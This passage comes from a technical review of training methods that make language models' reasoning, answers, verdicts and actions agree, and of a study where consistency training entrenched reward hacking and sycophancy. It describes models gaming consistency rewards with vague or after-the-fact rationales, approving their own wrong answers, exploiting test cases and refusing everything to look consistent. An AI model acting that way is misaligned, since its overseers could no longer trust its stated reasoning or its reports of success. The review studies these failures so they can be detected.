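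ReBel also compares actions only between steps where the agent listed the same claims. If two attempts both list the mug as being on countertop 2 and only one succeeds, the choice of action is more likely to be the reason.

Tang and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to complete 93.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% under GRPO. Most of the gain came from having the agent write out its claims and from comparing steps with the same claims, rather than from checking the claims. In a comparison that added these parts one at a time, GRPO alone reached 60.9%, writing out claims raised this to 78.1%, and comparing steps with the same claims raised it to 93.0%. Adding the reward for accurate claims raised it to 96.9%. That last increase amounts to five of the 128 test tasks and is smaller than the typical variation between training runs (4.1 points).

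The paper reports how often the agent succeeded, but not how often its claims were true. In the mug example, the agent also predicted what it would see after each action, and many of these predictions were wrong. It expected to find apples, bread and forks on the coffee machine, found nothing there, and repeated the prediction. ReBel doesn't directly check that the action follows from the claims. An agent that records the mug's location correctly but walks the other way still gets its reward for accuracy, and only the reward for finishing the task discourages this.

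### Why vague reasoning can pay

A vague rationale can't contradict an action, and the phone agent's reward gives it half the maximum score. If a clear match scores 1 and a clear contradiction scores 0, a specific rationale scores higher on average only when the agent acts on it more than half the time.

Before any training, the phone agent's average consistency reward was 0.45, so it would have scored higher by always giving vague rationales, which receive a neutral score. Fine-tuning on good examples raised the average to 0.70 before reinforcement learning began, so specific rationales then scored better overall. Vague rationales stayed rare, at 1.0% of steps under GRPO with the consistency reward and 1.6% without it. Hu and colleagues chose the neutral score so that rationales the rules can't interpret wouldn't give the agent a misleading training signal. But vague rationales still score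 higher on any screen where the agent usually does something other than what it says, which is where a user most needs a clear statement.

The driving critic's training was more lenient. Foutter and colleagues told Gemini to mark a justification as consistent with the path if it was too vague to make a specific claim about the car's motion, so a vague justification can get full marks for matching the path. The planner can't be entirely vague, because it must also name a maneuver from the list, and the critic checks the path against that maneuver. The paper doesn't report whether the justifications became vaguer during training. Grading them against reference reasoning, as *Alpamayo-R1* does, encourages more specific justifications but requires a good reference for every example.

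ReBel doesn't penalize claims that can't be checked against observations, so its agent could also benefit from making few testable claims. Tang and colleagues limit this by fixing in advance the kinds of claims the agent makes, such as where objects are. They acknowledge that tasks with other kinds of observations would need a different format.

### Reasoning written to fit the action

A model can choose an action before it finishes reasoning and then write a rationale to match. Such a rationale can be specific, fit the scene and predict the action, and so earn every reward described here. Foutter and colleagues concede this. They prove that a perfect critic will find every link consistent if a planner's reasoning determines its path, but that it may also find them consistent when the planner computes its path without using the reasoning.

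They also tested two rewards aimed more directly at the connection between the reasoning and the path. The first rewarded the planner when its reasoning made it more confident in the path it had chosen. After this training, all five links were consistent in only 25.0% of scenes, fewer than before reinforcement learning. The planner can also earn this reward by inventing a reason for a path it has already settled on, since announcing a left turn makes a left turn easier to predict. The second rewarded the planner when it was more confident in its path after its own reasoning than after reasoning for a different maneuver. Consistency reached 43.9%, about the same as with a reward for the path alone. These scores measure whether the reasoning and the path fit together, so they don't show whether the path came to depend more on the reasoning.

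Huang and colleagues' shuffle offers some protection, because the model has to choose again after it finishes reasoning. However, the model still has the question and the video, so it could reach the same answer both times without using its reasoning.

### Agreeing on the wrong action

A model can also earn a consistency reward for a wrong action that matches its stated reasoning. When Hu and colleagues rewarded their phone agent only for consistency, its success on ordinary steps fell to 5.7%. It chose the right type of action on 98% of traps, which all call for a system button, but on only 6% of ordinary steps, so it was apparently pressing Back or Home almost everywhere. Giving most of the weight to the correct action prevented this. With the 85–15 split, a correct action that contradicts its rationale earns at least 0.85, while a completely wrong action that matches its rationale earns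 at most 0.15.

Huang and colleagues deliberately give a reward of 0.3 for agreement on a wrong answer, and suggest that this stabilizes training by encouraging coherent reasoning. Removing this reward lowered accuracy on MMVU from 65.6% to 64.3%, and raising it to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 62.9%. But a small reward can have a large effect under GRPO. Suppose the model answers a hard question wrongly four times, and only one rationale leads to the same wrong answer after the shuffle. The extra rewards are 0.3, 0, 0 and 0. If the four responses' other rewards are equal, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58, the same as for one correct answer among four. Training can therefore reinforce a consistent mistake as strongly as it would a correct answer on questions that the model always gets wrong.

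A stricter approach is to make agreement a condition of receiving any reward. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that searches long videos by choosing which frames to view. At first they gave a bonus for these searches regardless of the final answer, and the model often collapsed into repeating the same action. Giving the bonus only for correct answers solved that problem, but it still reinforced runs in which the model decided to view one part of the video and then requested another. They added rules that set the whole reward to zero, even for a correct answer, when an action is found to contradict the reasoning before it. A wrong answer receives no reward for being consistent.

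## Training a model to endorse the answers it gives

Rewards for acting on a rationale are based on comparing an action with the text written before it. A model can also contradict an answer after giving it. ChatGPT, for example, added 7 and 8 and then rejected its own answer. Li and colleagues developed a score for this kind of contradiction and then a training method to reduce it, which later methods have extended.

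### Scoring agreement without an answer key

The score uses two prompts. A *generator query*, such as "what is 7+8?", asks the model for an answer. A *validator query*, such as "7+8=15, true or false?", then asks the same model whether that answer is correct.

Because a model that approved everything would always agree with itself, Li and colleagues request a wrong answer at random, and the score depends on which kind they requested. Let *r* be 1 if the generator query asks for a right answer and −1 if it asks for a wrong one. Let *v* be 1 if the model then calls the answer correct and −1 if it calls it incorrect. The score for one item is:

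$$c=\mathbb{1}[\,r=v\,]$$

The score is 1 if *r* and *v* match and 0 if they don't. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to give a right and a wrong answer to 89,541 − 9,374, and it gives 80,167 and 98,815. If the validator query shows 80,167, *r* is 1, and the reply "true" scores 1. If it shows 98,815, *r* is −1, and the same reply scores 0. A model that always says "true" therefore averages 50%.

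Some tasks have no clear right answer. When the task is to make a sentence funnier, the validator query shows the original and the rewrite as options A and B and asks which is funnier. The order is random, so a model that always picks A scores 50%.

The formula doesn't include the true answer, so a model that gave 80,157 as its right answer and then confirmed it would score 1. This makes the score easy to compute, but it also means the score can't detect a mistake that the model makes twice.

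Requesting wrong answers at random also leaves the model some shortcuts. For example, the wrong answer 98,815 is larger than 89,541, so a model can reject it without subtracting. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model shown wrong answers it had not produced changed 75% of the plausible ones, 93% of the clearly wrong ones and 99% of those that belonged to a different question. Training could therefore raise the score by making the deliberate mistakes more obvious. In the rewriting task, the rewrite is always the consistent choice, so a model could score perfectly just by recognizing its own writing.

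### Training on the pairs that match

GPT-4 averaged 75.8% on five tasks, with large differences between them. It scored 95.3% on trivia questions but only 52.0% on a task where it had to stay in character while writing something its character would disagree with. Alpaca-30B, a weaker open model, averaged 59.9% on six tasks.

Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B with a method they call *consistency fine-tuning*. The model answers a batch of generator queries and judges its own answers. The researchers discard every pair with a score of 0 and fine-tune the model on the rest, to increase:

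$$\log p_\theta(\text{answer}\mid\text{generator query})+\log p_\theta(\text{verdict}\mid\text{validator query})$$

Here *p<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability the model assigns to a response given a query. The model thus learns to imitate its own answers and verdicts from the cases where the two matched. The trained model then produces a new batch in which more pairs match, and the researchers fine-tune the original model again on this larger set of matches. The table shows results averaged over the six tasks.

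| Training | Consistency | Answer quality | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 63.9% | 79.9% |
| All pairs, unfiltered | 63.4% | 64.2% | 81.1% |
| Matching pairs, round 1 | 85.9% | 76.4% | 87.2% |
| Matching pairs, round 2 | 93.0% | 77.5% | 88.3% |
| Matching pairs, round 3 | 94.1% | 73.9% | 88.4% |

Training on unfiltered pairs changed little, so the gains came from the filter. Consistency starts at 65.1% here, not 59.9%, mainly because the model wrote out its reasoning on two arithmetic tasks. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 60% to 93%, which combines the lower starting point with the round 2 result. It also gives average gains of 16% in answer quality and 6.3% in validator accuracy, while the main text gives 14% and 6.5%. More than half of the round 2 gain in answer quality came from the task of staying in character, where the score rose from 41.8% to 85.5%.

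The model also became more consistent on material it hadn't trained on. Consistency rose from 65.9% to 87.1% on new writing styles, from 71.4% to 86.1% on a different set of factual questions, and from 75.3% to 89.9% on new categories of harmful questions. These tests all closely resemble the training tasks, so they don't show whether a model that learns to agree with itself about arithmetic also does so about a very different subject, such as jokes.

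### When the filter helps and when it doesn't

A model can improve by training on only those of its own answers that it judges to be right. Suppose it gets 70 of 100 answers right, and its judgments are correct 80% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. It approves 56 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. About 90% of these 62 answers are right, so the model trains on better answers than it usually gives.

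More generally, let *g* be the share of answers that are right, *a* the rate at which the model approves right answers, and *b* the rate at which it approves wrong ones:

$$\text{share right after filtering}=\frac{g\,a}{g\,a+(1-g)\,b}$$

This is higher than *g* only if *a* is greater than *b*. In the example, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2, because the verdicts go wrong independently of the answers.

Suppose 10 of the 30 wrong answers come from a wrong rule the model has learned, such as always working from left to right, so that 2 + 3 × 4 gives 20. The model applies the same rule when it checks its answers, so it approves all ten.

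| Wrong answers that the verdicts share | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 6 | 90% |
| 10 of 30 | 56 | 14 | 80% |
| All 30 | 56 | 30 | 65% |

In the middle row, the filter still helps overall, but left-to-right mistakes make up 14% of the training data, up from 10% of the original answers. In the last row, the answers that pass the filter are worse overall than the original ones, because the model rejects some right answers and no wrong ones. More rounds can't remove a shared mistake, since each instance of it scores 1.

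Li and colleagues' results partly fit this account. On trivia questions, answers in the matching pairs were right 10 percentage points more often than answers in the other pairs. When the answers started out much better than the verdicts, or the reverse, training mostly improved the weaker of the two.

In one of the paper's arithmetic tasks, the model may make the same mistakes when checking answers as when producing them. The task is to change one number in an equation such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 so that the total becomes 52. Between rounds 2 and 3, consistency stayed at about 97%, but the share of right answers fell from 62.5% to 47.5%. If both figures come from similar problems, and half the queries asked for a right answer, the model must have approved nearly nine in ten of its wrong answers. In that case, the validator accuracy of 96.3% that the paper reports for this task must come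 from a different set of answers.

Direct tests also suggest that a model's answers and its judgments of them tend to share mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written each one. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher if it had written the answer itself. The comparison accounted for differences in how lenient the models were and how convincing the mistakes were.

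### How newer models score

Newer models can score very well or quite badly on self-consistency, depending on the test. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked models for examples and non-examples of concepts such as slant rhyme, then asked the same models to classify them. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, in 1.5%.

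The models' ranking reversed on a harder test. Each model wrote new exam questions, answered some correctly and others slightly wrongly on purpose, and then graded the answers. Slight errors are much harder to catch than an answer like 98,815. For o3-mini, 33% of grades conflicted with whether the model had meant the answer to be correct, compared with 23% for GPT-4o.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran twelve such tests on ten models, scaling the scores so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, scored 0.96 when it listed attributes that a concept lacks and then checked the list. Its score was hardly distinguishable from chance (0.13, with a standard error of 0.16) when it had to edit a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct and then answer the edited question.

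They also compared these scores with a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, though, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. The comparison covered only ten models, so the pattern may reflect some other difference between them, but it is still a reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone.

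### Comparing whole rankings

A score based on the answers a model gives doesn't cover the answers it nearly gave. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as consistent only if it ranks many candidate answers in the same order when answering as when judging them. Gemma-2-2B, for example, confirms that a poodle is a mammal but gives "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". Conversely, "fruit" is its most likely completion for olives, but it denies that olives are fruit.

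The researchers measure the correlation between how likely the model is to give each candidate and how likely it is to say "yes" to it, with 100 as a perfect match. They then train on pairs of candidates. If the model is more likely to give candidate *w* than candidate *l*, the training reduces this loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid w)-\log p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid l)]\big)$$

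The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sensitive the loss is to a difference. The loss falls as "yes" becomes more likely for *w* than for *l*. RankAlign therefore changes the model's verdicts to fit its answers, while consistency fine-tuning can change both.

RankAlign raised the correlation by 31.8 points on average. For Gemma-2-2B, it rose from 76.4 to 94.2 on naming the category of a thing, such as "mammal" for a poodle. But the training also changes the parameters that produce the answers, and the answers sometimes got much worse. On trivia questions, Gemma's correlation rose from 19.4 to 56.8, while its score out of 100 for how highly it ranked the right answer fell from 52.8 to 9.6. The scores of two Llama models fell only a little. Training on one task also had uneven effects on others. Training Gemma on categories raised its correlation on synonyms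 by 13.4 points, but training it on trivia lowered its correlation on categories by 20.3 points.

Matching the rankings exactly would also be a mistake. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, so a good validator should accept both, but a good generator will name helium far more often. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this in a method called FLORA. One version scores a candidate *y* by comparing its probability when the prompt asks for a right answer with its probability when the prompt asks for a wrong one:

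$$s(y)=\log p(y\mid\text{right answer requested})-\log p(y\mid\text{wrong answer requested})$$

Suppose helium has a probability of 0.5 under the prompt for right answers and 0.005 under the prompt for wrong ones, and oganesson has 0.001 and 0.00001. Both are 100 times more likely under the first prompt, so they get the same score.

On a similar task of naming members of a category, this correction raised the correlation for an untrained Gemma-2-9B from 31.5 to 48.0, so part of the apparent disagreement came from how common the words were. FLORA then trains the model's answers to follow its verdicts, the reverse of RankAlign, using some answers labeled right or wrong. On programming problems, it brought the correlation for a larger Gemma model to 76.3, compared with 40.9 for RankAlign. However, Rodriguez and colleagues tested how the model ranked fixed sets of answers, and they don't show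 that the answers it gives improved.

### The return of "always correct"

Reinforcement learning brings back the problem that the random requests solved. If a model's verdicts determine the reward for its answers, and the same parameters produce both, training can raise the reward by making the verdicts more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) counters this by also training the verdicts on examples with known labels and penalizing approval of responses that failed a stricter check. The labels are outside information, which consistency fine-tuning does not use.

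*CoVerRL* (2026) tries to train a model without labels. It treats the model's most frequent answer as correct, trains the model to tell that answer from others, and uses the model's improved verdicts to filter out mistakes that most of its attempts share. This can work only if the verdicts catch some of these shared mistakes.

### One ability or two habits

When a model answers "15", it barely acts, since the answer's only effect is that the user receives it. The verdict is just more text about the same sum. The training objective also allows a model to learn the answer and the verdict separately, because it adds a term for each and links them only through the choice of examples. A model could satisfy it by memorizing "15" for one wording and "true" for the other.

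Some evidence suggests that small models compute answers and check them separately. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models worked solutions to word problems with simple sums. The models could always compute the sum themselves, and they usually detected the error when a solution contained "5+8=13" but ended with 16 apples. When the solution contained "5+8=16" and also ended with 16 apples, Qwen2.5-1.5B classified only about 12% of the test pairs correctly. The models mostly checked whether the digits matched, and they did so in their middle layers, before the later layers had finished computing the sum. Copying activity from a late layer into an early one largely closed the gap between computing sums and checking them.

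Training can also improve a model's answers without improving its judgment of answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded small Qwen models for solving mathematics problems correctly. Their accuracy at judging another model's solutions hardly changed for the smallest model, fell by 4.6 points for the middle one and rose by 4.4 for the largest. But models rewarded only for judging their own solutions correctly became about as good at solving problems as the models trained to solve them. Judging and solving therefore seem to rely partly on the same abilities, at least when the training rewards verdicts for being correct and not just for matching the model's answers.

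A more demanding test would require the model to use its answer in a later decision. A model planning a route could calculate that a 7-tonne truck with 8 tonnes of cargo weighs 15 tonnes, and confirm that total when checking its work. Its generator-validator consistency would be perfect even if it then sent the truck over a bridge with a 10-tonne limit.

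## Making a model's answers agree with each other

Generator-validator training compares an answer with a verdict on that answer. A self-consistency objective can compare any outputs that ought to match, such as several attempts at one problem, answers to logically related questions, or replies to the same question in two different wordings. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, describe such methods with one formula:

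$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\big[\,d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\,f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\big]$$

*x* is a prompt, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two *perturbations*, such as two wordings or two random samples. The function *f* picks out what to compare, usually the model's output, and *d* is the distance between the two results. 𝔼 is the average of this distance over prompts and perturbations, and training is meant to reduce it.

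Suppose someone asks a route planner about each of ten bridges twice, once neutrally and once after remarking that the bridge looks fine. If *d* is 0 when the two answers match and 1 when they differ, and they differ for three bridges, the loss is 0.3. A planner that always says "no" has a loss of zero, so each method needs something else to keep the model's answers informative.

### Rewarding the majority answer

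Like *CoVerRL*, several methods treat a model's most frequent answer as correct, and the simplest reward it directly. If five of eight attempts at a problem give 15 and three give 16, only the five earn a reward, even if 16 is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can also earn the reward every time by answering "0" to every problem.

Their alternative, CoVo, is also based on how the model reaches each answer. The model writes several rationales for one problem, which lead to different final answers. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each of those answers at points along each rationale. A rationale's *consistency* is the share of points at which its own final answer is the most probable. Its *volatility* is the position of the last point at which another answer was more probable, divided by the number of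 points.

Two rationales can have the same consistency but different volatility. If each has five points, numbered 0 to 4, and a rival answer leads at points 0 and 1 in the first and at points 0 and 3 in the second, both have a consistency of 3/5. The first is steadier, with a volatility of 1/5 compared with 3/5 for the second.

A simple reward would subtract volatility from consistency, which gives 0.4 and 0 here, and average the result over all rationales with the same final answer. Zhang and colleagues instead represent each rationale as an arrow, with consistency as its length and volatility as its angle, and reward the length of the average arrow. This limits the influence of one unusual rationale. However, only differences in angle shorten the average arrow, so under this formula a group of rationales that all waver equally late is not penalized for wavering. A separate bonus rewards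 the model for exploring less probable steps, and reinforcement learning then updates the model's parameters.

After this training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 68.2% of problems on a standard mathematics test, compared with 65.4% for the untrained model with worked examples in its prompt. A small Llama model reached 51.2%, close to the 51.8% it reached when trained using GRPO with the correct answers.

CoVo relies on the observation that correct rationales tend to settle on their answer early. But a model that confidently applies a wrong rule can also settle early and would earn the same reward.

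### Making related claims fit together

Logic provides another check, because some answers rule out others. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, used this to correct a model's answers without training the model. They asked a question-answering model called Macaw thousands of yes-or-no questions about animals and plants, and stored each answer with the model's confidence in it. They also supplied 2,612 weighted rules, such as "if X is a bird, X has wings". Agreement was the share of applicable rules that the stored answers obeyed:

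$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{\text{rules broken}}{\text{rules whose condition the system accepts}}$$

Macaw classified a pine as a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. A program called a constraint solver searched for the way to resolve such conflicts with the lowest total penalty, based on the weight of each broken rule and the model's confidence in each answer that would be changed. The solver rejected "vertebrate" because rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with "tree".

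The system also added Macaw's earlier answers to the prompt. Macaw's answer to whether a swallow has gills was yes, but it changed to no when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. Using both mechanisms raised consistency from 72.5% for the raw answers to 97.0%. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 86.6%, measured by F1, which penalizes both missed truths and false claims.

A system that answered no to every question would break few of these rules, because its answers would seldom meet their conditions. Kassner and colleagues therefore added weaker rules in the other direction, such as one that something with a tail must be a dog, a cat or another animal on a list. These rules could also cause mistakes. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed the answer because rats have tails and catch mice, and the weak rules about these traits together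 outweighed it.

A newer method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), trains the model itself and needs far fewer rules. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a pretrained model and a set of unlabeled claims. They search for a set of true-or-false labels, *D*, with a high score:

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

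The first part, *mutual predictability*, measures how well the model predicts the label *y* of each claim *x* from all the other claims and their labels. The second part, *I*, counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two.

One of their examples has four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
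4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The claims in each pair must have opposite labels to be logically consistent, but labeling claims 1 and 3 true is as consistent as labeling claims 2 and 4 true. Mutual predictability is higher when claims 2 and 4 are labeled true, because that labeling fits what the pretrained model has learned about the word "harmless".

The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a poor starting point, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

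On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 90.9% accuracy after ICM training, compared with 92.0% after training on the correct labels. An earlier method, which looked for a logically consistent pattern in the model's internal activity, reached 63.0%. ICM reached 68.0% accuracy at judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, compared with 65.5% for training on human annotators' labels.

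Mutual predictability has a degenerate solution, because labels are easy to predict if they are all the same. Without the check for contradictions, the search almost always ended in this solution on the response-comparison task, but rarely on TruthfulQA.

The labels can also be coherent but track the wrong property. When Wen and colleagues secretly decided that the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing would lead the model to connect the sun with quality. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested related methods on online comments. Even when the model was prompted to identify sexually explicit comments, the labels from all but one method matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better, apparently because toxicity was the more prominent feature to the model.

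*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes an explanation for why coherence helps. It defines coherence as the joint probability a model assigns to a set of its behaviors, and argues that a pretrained model's probabilities are the best available guide to which sets are plausible. On this account, the method still depends on supervision, which comes partly from the pretraining text. Optimizing for coherence can bring out what a model has already learned, but it can't correct errors the model has learned consistently.

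### Ignoring a misleading cue

Models often change their answers to suit the user, a fault called *sycophancy*. *Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to prevent this with pairs of prompts. In one of Africa and Mani's pairs, the clean prompt just asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. In the other prompt, the user suggests 14 and asks whether that is right.

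The model answers the clean prompt, and its own answer becomes the target for the prompt with the cue. In Africa and Mani's version, agreement means giving each possible next token *v* the same probability under both prompts. With their settings, the loss at each position in the text is:

$$-\sum_v p_\theta(v\mid\text{clean})\,\log p_\theta(v\mid\text{cue})$$

Suppose the model gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 14 a probability of 0.1 under the clean prompt, but 0.3 and 0.7 after the user's suggestion. The loss is about 1.12, and it would fall to 0.33 if the two distributions matched. The update treats the clean probabilities as fixed, so it pulls the biased answer toward the clean one. If the clean answer is wrong, the model learns to keep giving it even when a user suggests a different one.

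A model can also be consistent across framings simply by refusing every request. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) measures whether models take the same position when one prompt asks them to argue for a view and another asks them to argue against it, and it gives full marks for refusing both. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had similar scores (68.8 and 68.3 out of 100), but Haiku refused both requests in 15.1% of pairs and Sonnet in only 2.4%.

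BCT's effect depends heavily on the model being trained. When Africa and Mani applied it to models they had already made sycophantic, sycophancy fell in only 7 of 20 runs and rose by 10 percentage points on average. They suggest that such models already behave sycophantically on clean prompts, so the training reinforces that behavior. This explanation doesn't fit their own example well, since its clean prompt contains no suggestion to agree with. They note that the same kind of training helped in earlier work on ordinary models, whose clean answers are usually not sycophantic.

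### Training models that are already flawed

The result for BCT comes from a larger experiment in which Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, applied seven methods to models with known faults. They fine-tuned seven open models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, to show one of four faults:

- *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases.
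- *Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behavior that appears after narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice.
- Sycophancy came from about 20 arithmetic examples in which the user was always right. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too.
- A *spurious correlation* is a misleading shortcut. The models learned to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned the ambiance.

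For each fault, the researchers made five versions of each smaller model and one of each of the two 70B models, for a total of 108 flawed models. They then applied the seven methods.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Sample three answers and keep the one the model finds most probable per token |
| Diverse decoding | Generate three answers in different ways and keep the one a separate ranking model prefers |
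| Multi-view consistency | Answer plainly, with reasoning and as structured data, and keep the plain answer if it matches either of the others |
| Self-refinement | Write a draft and keep the improved version |
| Self-rewarding | Write an answer, score it from 0 to 5 and keep it with the score attached |
| BCT | Match the output under a biasing cue to the output without it |
| Activation consistency training | Do the same for the model's internal activity |

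The first five methods produce answers to new prompts, and the flawed model then trains on those answers. Some of these methods promote consistency only in a loose sense. Self-rewarding, for example, keeps every answer, whatever its score.

The researchers counted the runs in which the fault became less common. The last column below leaves out BCT and activation consistency training.

| Fault | Runs in which it fell | Share, all methods | Share, first five methods |
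|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 115 of 160 | 71.9% | 64% |
| Reward hacking | 111 of 175 | 63.4% | 53% |
| Spurious correlation | 86 of 173 | 49.7% | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 43 of 174 | 24.7% | 25% |

The paper reports 602 runs in total, but these rows add up to 682. The stated total appears to include only 80 runs for BCT and activation consistency training combined, while the detailed results have 80 for each.

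The rise in sycophancy is the best supported of these findings, since it appears with or without BCT and activation consistency training. The fall in reward hacking depends largely on those two methods, which reduced it in 39 of 40 runs. They may have done so partly by damaging the models, since a model that has lost much of its ability would also be worse at exploiting tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, models averaged 25.7% after BCT and 28.2% after activation consistency training, compared with about 52% after the other methods. These averages come from an appendix, and the paper's tables of exam scores don't fully agree with one another.

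Model size also affected the results. On the 70B models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may exploit tests in a more stable way, which would make the behavior harder to disrupt, but ten runs are too few to establish this.

Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed in the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions. Ordinary chat models may therefore be less at risk than the overall figures suggest. In a separate test, however, compliance with harmful requests rose after consistency training in 489 of 494 runs, although the average remained low. The paper recommends testing a model for faults both before and after consistency training.

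### Does choosing among answers cause the change?

Several of these methods sample some answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove a proposition about when such a choice makes faults more common. Let *S* be an answer's score, and let *M* be 1 if the answer is faulty and 0 if it isn't. The chance that an answer with score *s* is faulty is:

$$\eta(s)=P(M=1\mid S=s)$$

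If η, the probability that an answer with a given score is faulty, never falls as the score rises, the best-scoring of *k* independent answers is at least as likely to be faulty as a random one, and this risk never falls as *k* grows. If η never rises with the score, the best-scoring answer is at most as likely to be faulty as a random one, and the risk never rises as *k* grows. Both results follow because adding answers can never lower the best score.

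Suppose half of a model's answers score high and are faulty 40% of the time, while the other half score low and are faulty 10% of the time. A random answer is faulty 25% of the time. Among three answers, all three score low with a probability of 1/8, and otherwise the chosen answer is a high-scoring one:

$$\tfrac{7}{8}\times 0.40+\tfrac{1}{8}\times 0.10=0.3625$$

Choosing the best of three therefore raises the share of faulty answers to 36.25%, and the share approaches 40% as the number of candidates grows. If the high-scoring answers had the 10% fault rate instead, choosing the best of three would lower the share to 13.75%.

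In the experiments, though, scores mostly predicted faults poorly. For one 70B model, the rate of reward hacking stayed between 47% and 56% in every tenth of the answers, ranked by score. Choosing answers by such a score can change the rate by only a few points, which is too little to explain the larger shifts.

An experiment by Africa and Mani supports this. They varied the number of candidates in three of the methods on one model with the reward-hacking fault. Self-rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22.0 points with a single candidate, which leaves nothing to choose from, but by only 7.3 points with sixteen. Self-confidence reduced it by 17.1 points with one candidate and 9.8 points with sixteen.

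*Greedy self-training* trains the model on one of its own answers to each prompt, generated by always taking the most probable next token. It reduced reward hacking in 70% of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as the full methods did. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers therefore seems to account for more of the reduction than selecting among them does.

Sycophancy followed a different pattern. On average, it rose by 4.2 to 7.8 points under four of the five answer-producing methods but fell by 0.7 points under greedy self-training. Selecting or refining answers may therefore add to sycophancy, but the evidence is weak. In comparisons on the same models, only multi-view consistency increased sycophancy significantly more than greedy self-training did. Unlike greedy self-training, most of the other methods used random sampling, which could account for some of the difference.

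It is less clear why training a model on its own answers should improve it. Always taking the most probable token can filter out behavior that appears only occasionally. That could explain the result for emergent misalignment, which appeared in 18% of answers before training, but not for reward hacking, which appeared in 76%. Africa and Mani propose that training weakens unstable faults and strengthens stable ones. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and confirmation, while the ways of exploiting tests varied widely. As evidence, they report that an 8B and a 70B model differed about ten times as much in their reward-hacking answers as in their sycophantic ones. But a difference between two models doesn't directly show how stable a fault is within one model, and they leave the full causal explanation open.

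### From statements to actions

Like generator-validator training, these methods mostly make a model's statements agree with its other statements. For example, a route planner's warnings about a weak bridge could meet all three kinds of objective, and the planner could still send a truck across it.

The general formula doesn't require this limit. Its function *f* could pick out a warning under one prompt and a route under another, if someone defined the distance between them. Pres and colleagues make a similar distinction between objectives that compare ordinary outputs with each other and objectives that compare a model's description of its behavior with the behavior itself. They hope that training on some kinds of consistency will make models consistent in other ways too, much as training on some instructions helps models follow new ones. They also warn that observable consistency doesn't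 guarantee honesty.

Researchers could test whether training a model to give consistent answers also makes its actions match its statements. For example, they could train a route-planning model only to answer questions about bridges consistently, then count how many trucks it sends over bridges it calls unsafe.

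## Training self-descriptions and conduct to match each other

Xu and colleagues trained models on words alone or on deeds alone. To measure the effect, they built the Words and Deeds Consistency Test, a set of 1,225 paired questions.

### Training one side alone

Each pair has a "word" question, which asks for the model's view, and a "deed" question, which describes a situation and asks what the model would do. For example, a "word" question asks whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate. In the matching "deed" question, the model plays a summer-camp counselor choosing between an obstacle course for individuals and a team challenge. Most pairs concern opinions or ethical values, and the rest cover personal values and economic theory. GPT-4 wrote the "deed" questions, and two graduate students checked them and rewrote about 15%.

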